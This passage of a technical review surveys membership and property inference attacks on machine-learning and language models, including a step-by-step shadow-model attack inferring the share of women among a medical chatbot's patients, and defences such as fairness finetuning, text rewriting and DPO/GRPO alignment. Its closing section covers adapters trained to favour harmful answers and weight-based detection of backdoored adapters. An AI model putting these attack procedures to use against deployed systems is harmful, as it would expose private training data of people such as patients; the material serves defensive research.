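The team also plotted the parameters of 2,000 models per dataset with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a map. Without using property labels, t-SNE separated the digit models well enough that a simple rule based on distance from the centre of the map was right 86.7% of the time. The rule was right 72.0% of the time for the face models, and the census models did not separate. Stock and colleagues conclude that a property affects so many parameters that no adjustment after training is likely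 to remove it completely without harming the model.

Their shadow and victim models appear to have been trained on the same datasets, so the initial accuracies are probably higher than an outsider could achieve. This may also have helped separate the digit and face models on the map.

Finally, the team altered the training data. Adding random noise to the digit images cut the attack's accuracy from 100% to 51% and lowered the victims' own accuracy by 1.3 points. On the faces, the same kind of noise cut the attack's accuracy from 86.5% to 52% but lowered the victims' by 13 points. On the census data, the attack's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 61.5% when the team trained the victims on artificial records generated from the real ones, and to 63.5% when they removed the sex column.

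Stock and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker whose shadow models were trained on data altered in the same way, and they expect it to be weaker against such an attacker. These results are weak evidence of protection, given what happened with DP-SGD.

### Fairness training and rewritten text, 2026

Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, proposes a fairness constraint as a defence. The constraint, *equalised odds*, requires a model to have the same true-positive and false-positive rates for two groups, such as men and women. The owner trains a model on one group, then continues training on the other with a penalty for any difference in these rates. Mixing in 20% of the original data stops the model from forgetting the first group.

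Naidu measures leakage as the difference between the model's accuracy on the two groups. An attacker could use this gap to guess which group the model was first trained on. On census data, the gap fell from 14.3 to 2.5 percentage points for sex and from 15.3 to 3.7 for race. On loan applications, it fell from 14.0 to 6.0. On a dataset about reoffending, where the gap was already small, it rose slightly, from 2.0 to 3.4.

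Naidu treats a gap below ten points as undetectable, but an attacker may be able to exploit a much smaller one. If models first trained on men were always two points more accurate on men, and models first trained on women always two points more accurate on women, an attacker with enough test records could tell the two kinds apart every time. Naidu also proves that the fairness gap limits leakage, but the proof concerns how much one model's rate of positive predictions differs between the groups. It does not limit what an attacker could learn by comparing the victim with shadow models. Naidu acknowledges not having tested the defence against meta-classifiers.

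Wang and colleagues consider an owner who releases text instead of a model. The attacker needs no shadow models, because they can have a language model label each released text and then count the labels. Two methods of generating synthetic text with differential privacy, at values of ε from 1 to 4, did little to hide the label proportions, and the attacker's error barely changed with ε.

Their own method, QuanText, deliberately changes the proportions. The secret might be the share of tweets that favour a political position. The owner lists the attributes that should stay useful in the released text, such as topic and sentiment. These attributes may be correlated with the secret. The owner then prepares γ alternative distributions for each part of the data and picks one at random from the k closest to the truth, and a language model rewrites the texts to match. As γ/k fell from 12 to 2 on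 a collection of political tweets, the attacker's average error rose from about one percentage point to ten, while a combined usefulness score for the text fell from 0.85 to 0.77.

The random choice also puts a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn. With a single attribute and γ/k = 2, seeing the released text can at most double the attacker's chance of guessing the exact proportion, if the rewriting is perfect and the writing style reveals nothing. The limit loosens quickly with more attributes. For the tweets, which had three, it allows up to a 2,048-fold (2¹¹) increase, so the evidence of protection there comes from the experiment.

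Like balancing the data, QuanText and fairness training require the owner to choose the property in advance. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* instead examines a defence based on alignment training, which is meant to make language models behave as intended.

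## Applying the method to language models, 2023 to 2026

Each shadow model has to repeat the victim's training, so an attack with 128 shadow models takes 128 times the computation of that training. Developers train language models in two stages, the first of which takes far more computation. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, across a vast collection of text. In *fine-tuning*, training continues on a much smaller set, such as a hospital's conversations with patients. One graphics processor can sometimes fine-tune 128 small shadow models in less than a day, but almost no outsider has the computing power to repeat a leading company's pretraining run 128 times.

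### Membership in pretraining data

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how well membership inference could work if compute were not a constraint. They pretrained more than 4,000 models on C4, a public collection of web pages. The models used the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and had from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For each attack, they trained 128 shadow models, each on a random half of a pool of documents, then applied the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA.

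The team followed a common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, so 128 shadow models with a billion parameters each would process about 2.6 trillion tokens. The team trained each model for a single pass over its training data, as is usual in large training runs.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

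The attack beat guessing at every model size, but only barely at some. Its highest AUC was 0.699, and the AUC did not rise or fall steadily with size. Some of the variation may come from training settings. On the 140-million-parameter model, the attack had an AUC of 0.68 after one pass over the training data, but 0.57 in another experiment. The team attributes the difference to a different learning rate (the size of each parameter update). When they trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million documents, the attack worked better on the larger models.

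Training on the same documents more than once raised the attack's AUC. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.62 after one pass over the whole dataset and 0.74 after two passes over half of it. Against the 140-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. But the share of members found at the lowest false-positive rates did not rise with the AUC, and sometimes fell.

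Even the attack's most confident predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from random choice. Documents seen late in training were easier to identify, and longer documents often were too. An attacker who could identify a document could not necessarily extract it. An attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce a passage from even the most exposed of the 713.

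The number of shadow models affected which attack worked best. RMIA was designed to need few shadow models, and with four it had an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.59 for LiRA. With 64, LiRA had an AUC of 0.68 and RMIA had 0.66.

These results are close to the best an attacker could expect against models of this kind, because the shadow models had the victim's architecture, training settings and data source. Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 without training any shadow models. Hayes and colleagues point out that those studies took their non-members from text published after the victim's training data ended, so an attack could score well by recognising newer text.

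### Membership in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuned models are more exposed to membership inference, since developers often make several passes over a small dataset. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.775 on models fine-tuned with cautious settings, and finds that access to the base model increases the risk. If the base model is public, an attacker can look for texts that the fine-tuned model predicts much better than the base model does, which may have been in the fine-tuning data.

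*Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* tested how well a meta-classifier transfers in this setting. A *masked diffusion* model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. The study fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model separately on 1,000 texts from each of six collections, including scientific papers, computer code and web pages. Each run made five passes over the texts and took six or seven minutes on one graphics processor.

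To test a text, the attacker hides 5%, 20%, 35% and 50% of its tokens in turn and measures the model's error in restoring them, which tends to be lower for members. The attacker also records how uncertain the predictions are, the size of the model's internal activations, and its *attention*, which controls how much each token's processing draws on other tokens. These measurements give 46 features per text. The meta-classifier, which combines many small decision trees, learns from three shadow models, each with about 1,000 training texts.

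The table gives averages over the six collections. SAMA is an earlier attack that compares the victim's errors with the base model's and needs no shadow models.

| Attack | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the victim's labels, all features | 0.878 | 27.4% |
| Shadow models, all features | 0.858 | 19.5% |
| Shadow models, no attention features | 0.853 | 20.0% |
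| Shadow models, only error and uncertainty | 0.843 | 19.2% |
| Shadow models, only attention features | 0.525 | 1.6% |
| SAMA | 0.816 | 4.9% |

Eight features based on the model's error and uncertainty transferred almost as well as all 46. Attention features failed to transfer. Even with the victim's labels, no group of them had an average AUC above 0.53 when used alone, so there was hardly any signal to transfer. These results suggest a simpler explanation for the failure than the study's own, which is that attention patterns are specific to each kind of text.

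The study also overstates the mismatch by describing the shadow models' training data as coming from unrelated domains. The data came from a pool covering all six collections, including the victim's, although the texts were different. The test therefore shows transfer to new texts of familiar kinds.

The results behind these averages vary widely by collection. On scientific papers, the attack found 26.9% of members with the victim's labels but only 10.4% with shadow models, while on web pages the share rose from 37.7% to 40.4%. On computer code, the shadow attack's AUC was 0.755, lower than SAMA's 0.795. If each collection had 300 non-members in the test, as the study states, a false-positive rate of 1% allows only three false positives, so the shares of members found are imprecise.

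The attacker in this test has the victim model's parameters and the base model, knows the fine-tuning procedure, and lacks only the membership labels. But anyone who can submit partly hidden text and read the model's probabilities can compute the eight best features.

### Inferring the share of women among a chatbot's patients

*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) extended property inference to fine-tuned language models. It used ChatDoctor, a collection of written exchanges between patients and doctors. The main property to infer was the share of female patients. Patients sometimes state their sex and sometimes only imply it, for example by mentioning a pregnancy, so the team had GPT-4o label the conversations and dropped the unclear ones. This left 29,791 conversations, split about evenly between the victim models and the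 attacker.

They fine-tuned the victims in two ways. In *question-answering* mode, the model learns to predict only the doctor's reply. In *chat-completion* mode, it learns to predict the whole conversation, including the patient's message. This difference matters because the patient's sex usually appears there.

The shadow-model attack works as follows:

1. Build datasets in which 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of the patients are women, each the same size as the victim's.
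2. Fine-tune five or six shadow models at each of the seven ratios, using the victim's base model and procedure.
3. Have every model write about 300,000 texts from three general prompts, such as an opening in which a patient tells the doctor they have a medical question.
4. For each word, compute the share of a model's texts that contain it. Keep the few dozen words whose frequencies best predict the ratio.
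5. Fit a regression from those frequencies to the ratio, then apply it to the victim.

For one base model in chat-completion mode, the five best words were "his", "himself", "her", "he" and "female". Their frequencies correlated with the share of women at strengths of 0.93 to 0.96, negatively for the male words. In question-answering mode, the best words were less obvious, including "ovaries", "spotting" and "scanty", and the correlations were weaker, at about 0.8.

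Alternatively, the attacker uses the victim model to generate 2,000 texts from each prompt, labels the patient's sex in each with GPT-4o, and takes the share of women among the labelled texts as the estimate. This requires no shadow models, no data and no knowledge of how the owner trained the victim.

For each base model and mode, the team attacked nine victim models, three for each share of women (30%, 50% and 70%). The table gives the average error in percentage points, calculated from their results. An attacker who always answers 50% would have an average error of 13.3 points.

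| Base model | Question-answering: counting | Question-answering: keywords | Chat-completion: counting | Chat-completion: keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | 26.8 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

Counting was the most accurate method for all three chat-completion models, and its errors were very small. For Llama 3, 500 generated texts were enough to bring the error below two points. The keyword attack was the most accurate in question-answering mode, where counting did worse than always answering 50%. But the keyword attack's errors there were still large, and for Pythia it did only slightly better than always answering 50%.

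Counting fails in question-answering mode because the fine-tuned models keep much of the base models' bias toward writing about women. Women made up 63% to 68% of the patients in the base models' text, and question-answering training does not teach a model to write patients' messages. For Llama 1, the counting error was 1.5 points when the true share of women was 70%, close to the base model's tendency, and 36.5 points when it was 30%. Shadow models start from the same base model, so the regression can learn to correct for this bias.

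That correction depends on knowing the base model. When the team used Llama 3 shadow models to attack Llama 1 victims in question-answering mode, the error rose from about 7 percentage points to 20 for victims whose training data was 30% or 70% women. An attacker who always answered 50% would make the same error, so the attack had probably stopped detecting the property. In chat-completion mode, the mismatch had little effect.

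The test also favoured the keyword attack in two ways. The attacker's conversations came from the same collection as the victims' and differed only in the share of women. All three of the victims' shares were also among the seven used for the shadow models. A regression built from decision trees tends to predict values near those it was trained on, so its errors might be larger for a share such as 45%.

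Huang and colleagues also tried to infer what share of conversations concerned mental disorders (5.1%), digestive disorders (12.7%) and childbirth (10.6%). They tested only counting, because it is hard to build shadow data that matches the victim's in everything except several proportions at once. For mental and digestive disorders, errors were between 0.6 and 3.9 percentage points in both modes, probably because doctors' replies mention the diagnosis too. For childbirth, errors were between 4.6 and 8.0 points, which is large relative to the true share of 10.6%.

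Some of the small errors are weak evidence of leakage, because an ordinary guess can be close to the true share of a rare property. The Pythia base model, which had never seen the data, already came within 1.8 points of the correct share of mental disorders, and fine-tuning did not improve the estimate.

### Alignment training as a defence

In 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed changing a fine-tuned model's output rather than its training data. The owner chooses a target share, such as 50% women, and trains the model further until its generated text matches the target. The owner doesn't need the original data and doesn't have to repeat the original fine-tuning.

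They adapted two common alignment methods. One of them, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. If the model writes about too few women, the owner marks responses about women as preferred and responses about men as rejected.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) has the model write a group of responses, gives each a reward R_i, and compares it with the group:

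A_i = (R_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. Suppose 30% of the responses are about women and the target is 50%. Responses about women then get a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46. Each response about a woman has an A_i of about 1.5, and each response about a man about −0.7. The owner repeats the training with new responses until the share is within three percentage points of the target.

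The table gives the attacks' average errors, in percentage points, on Llama 1 models fine-tuned on ChatDoctor. Always answering 50% would again give an average error of 13.3. "Removing records" means balancing the data before fine-tuning. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

| Defence | Chat-completion: counting | Chat-completion: keywords | Question-answering: counting | Question-answering: keywords |
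|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 18.1 | 10.0 |
| Removing records | 13.9 | 13.4 | 18.5 | 21.0 |
| Changing the temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 | 13.0 | 17.8 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 14.8 | 13.9 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 28.8 |

Both kinds of alignment made counting useless in chat-completion mode. The keyword attack became less accurate but still did much better than the constant answer. Matching the share of women does not fully remove the differences in vocabulary that the keyword attack uses.

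The owner had aligned the models on the attacker's own prompts, so the team also tried four new ones, including role-play. On these prompts, the average error from counting was 4.2 points without a defence, 11.7 with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO, so the protection only partly carried over. The frequency of "her" still correlated with the true share of women at 0.90 or higher under both methods.

DPO reversed some of the patterns. Without a defence, models trained on more women used "his" less often on the new prompts (correlation −0.93), but after DPO they used it more often (0.54). The training had apparently overcorrected, which may also explain why counting did worse than a constant answer. An attacker could still learn from a reversed pattern by aligning their shadow models in the same way. The team did not test such an attacker, although copying the defence had helped attackers against differential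 privacy and data balancing.

The best evidence that alignment preserves usefulness comes from MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculation problems. Fine-tuning in chat-completion mode raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 17% to 37%, and accuracy stayed at 37% after alignment with DPO or GRPO. Removing records lowered it to 35%, and changing the temperature lowered it to 31%. On ChatDoctor, alignment left the quality score at about 0.84, but the base model scored 0.85 without fine-tuning, so that score could hardly reveal a loss of usefulness.

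MedCalc-Bench is weaker evidence of protection, because there was little leakage to prevent. The secret was whether 3%, 5% or 7% of the problems used a particular kidney-function equation. Always answering 5% would give an average error of 1.3 percentage points. Even without a defence, the keyword attack did only slightly better, with an error of about 0.9 points in both modes. Counting had an error of 1.0 points in chat-completion mode and 20.8 in question-answering mode.

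The defence can make the attacker more accurate if the target is close to the true share. In a test on two diagnoses at once, the team set both targets to 5%. For digestive disorders, whose true share was 12.7%, the attacker's counting error rose from 0.8 points to 4.1 with DPO and 4.9 with GRPO. For mental disorders, whose true share was 5.1%, the error fell from 2.9 points to 0.6 with DPO and 1.3 with GRPO. The attacker learns nothing new if the target is a publicly known number, but an owner who took the target from the private data would be disclosing the true share.

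### Reading the weights of fine-tuning adapters

Many developers fine-tune with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights fixed and learns a small correction. For a weight matrix W, the correction is the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a *rank* of 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so the correction needs only 65,536 numbers. Developers share these corrections as small files, called *adapters*, in large online collections, so an attacker or auditor can often obtain one. Adapters are also quick to train, which makes it practical to train thousands of shadow models.

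Adapters have a version of the problem that neuron order caused in ordinary networks, because different weights can produce the same correction. If B is a column containing 2 and 4, and A is a row containing 3 and 1, doubling B and halving A gives different files but the same product. At higher ranks, the attacker can replace B by BG and A by G⁻¹A for any invertible matrix G, so every correction has infinitely many equivalent descriptions.

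*Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) compared meta-classifiers that handle this in different ways. One reads the raw numbers without correcting for the problem. Another multiplies out BA, which is the same for every equivalent pair but very large. A third, GL-net, shrinks both matrices with learned layers and then multiplies them, which gives a small description that does not depend on G.

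GL-net was tested on 3,900 adapters for an image generator, each trained on 21 photographs of one celebrity. It inferred five attributes of the person, such as whether they had facial hair, with 91% accuracy, compared with 72% for a classifier given the adapters' raw weights. On another 2,046 adapters, GL-net inferred which of ten kinds of object were in the training images with 90% accuracy, while the classifier given raw weights did no better than guessing.

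Language adapters revealed much less about their data. The team fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model 2,000 times, each time on science questions from a random selection of 19 sources. The best meta-classifier, which used the multiplied-out matrices, was right 62.5% of the time about whether a given source was included. Yet GL-net's predictions of the adapted models' scores on a science test explained 99% of the variation between adapters. The weights carried information about the result of training, but only a little about which of several similar sources were used.

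A larger collection of adapters did not change this picture. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, rewrote each correction as a sum of simple parts:

BA = σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ + ... + σ_ru_rv_rᵀ

In this *singular value decomposition*, each σ is the strength of one part, and u and v are its output and input directions. The decomposition depends only on the product, so equivalent pairs get the same description. On adapters for a celebrity image generator, the method had an AUC of 0.90, the same as GL-net, and it did almost as well when tested on adapters for a slightly newer version of the base model. On 20,000 language adapters, each trained on a single online comment, its AUC for inferring the comment's emotions was 0.61, while the other methods' AUCs were close to 0.5.

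Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap between images and text. All 21 photographs show the same person, so every training step reinforces the same attributes. A single short comment gives the adapter far less to learn from, and science questions from different sources resemble each other.

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) tested an easier distinction under stricter conditions. Rane trained 36 adapters for a small Qwen model on 18 public datasets in five domains: medicine, computer code, mathematics, languages other than English, and fiction and poetry. The meta-classifier had to identify an adapter's domain without having been trained on any adapter from the same dataset. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. To compare levels of access, Rane gave the meta-classifier statistics of the weights, internal activations on 200 neutral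 prompts, or the text generated from those prompts.

| Features | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 42% | 19% to 64% |
| Activations | 61% | 42% to 81% |
| Generated text | 64% | 42% to 86% |

The intervals account for two adapters coming from each dataset. The interval for weights includes the 20% expected from guessing. As with the neural network for cancer patients, more access did not produce a better attack, though Rane's weight features were crude. They included the size of each correction and its σ values, but not the directions u and v.

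Rane's pilot study shows how easily a test can overstate such results. The meta-classifier scored 100% when its training data included another adapter trained on the same dataset. A check with shuffled labels showed that it was recognising the dataset rather than the domain. In the main experiment, it could still always use the weights to match two adapters trained on the same dataset, but this is useful only to someone who already has candidate datasets.

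The weight-based classifier also made errors when the adapters' rank changed. It was trained on adapters of rank 16 and labelled all five adapters of rank 64 as medical, although only one was. The predictions from generated text did not change with rank and were right for eight of the ten adapters of rank 8 or 64.

A different training method can cause a more complete failure. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, built 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Some came from ordinary fine-tuning on good responses, and others from DPO with reversed preferences, which taught the model to favour harmful or unhelpful answers. A classifier using the adapters' weights separated the harmful kind from the unhelpful with an AUC of 1.00, but that test had only five adapters. The adapters of each kind also appear to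 share the same 200 training examples, so the classifier may have recognised the examples.

Paul then tested a classifier trained on ordinary and DPO adapters on adapters made by *activation steering*, which are calculated directly instead of trained gradually. The classifier rated all of them less suspicious than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00. The steering adapters were poor examples of a real threat, since they all left the model unable to write coherent text. But the result still shows that a classifier can give confident, wrong answers about adapters made by a method missing from its training data.

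Such classifiers could let a website screen uploaded adapters without running them. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of backdoored and clean adapters for three families of language models, but leaves evasion by attackers to future work. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) addresses image adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material, which a safety team cannot lawfully use for training. It trains only harmless adapters with known subjects and uses related distinctions, such as the age of the people shown. It also varies the learning rate, rank, optimiser and captions at random to make the classifier less likely to depend on one training recipe. This should help with differences like the change of rank that misled Rane's classifier, but may not help with methods the safety team did not think to include.
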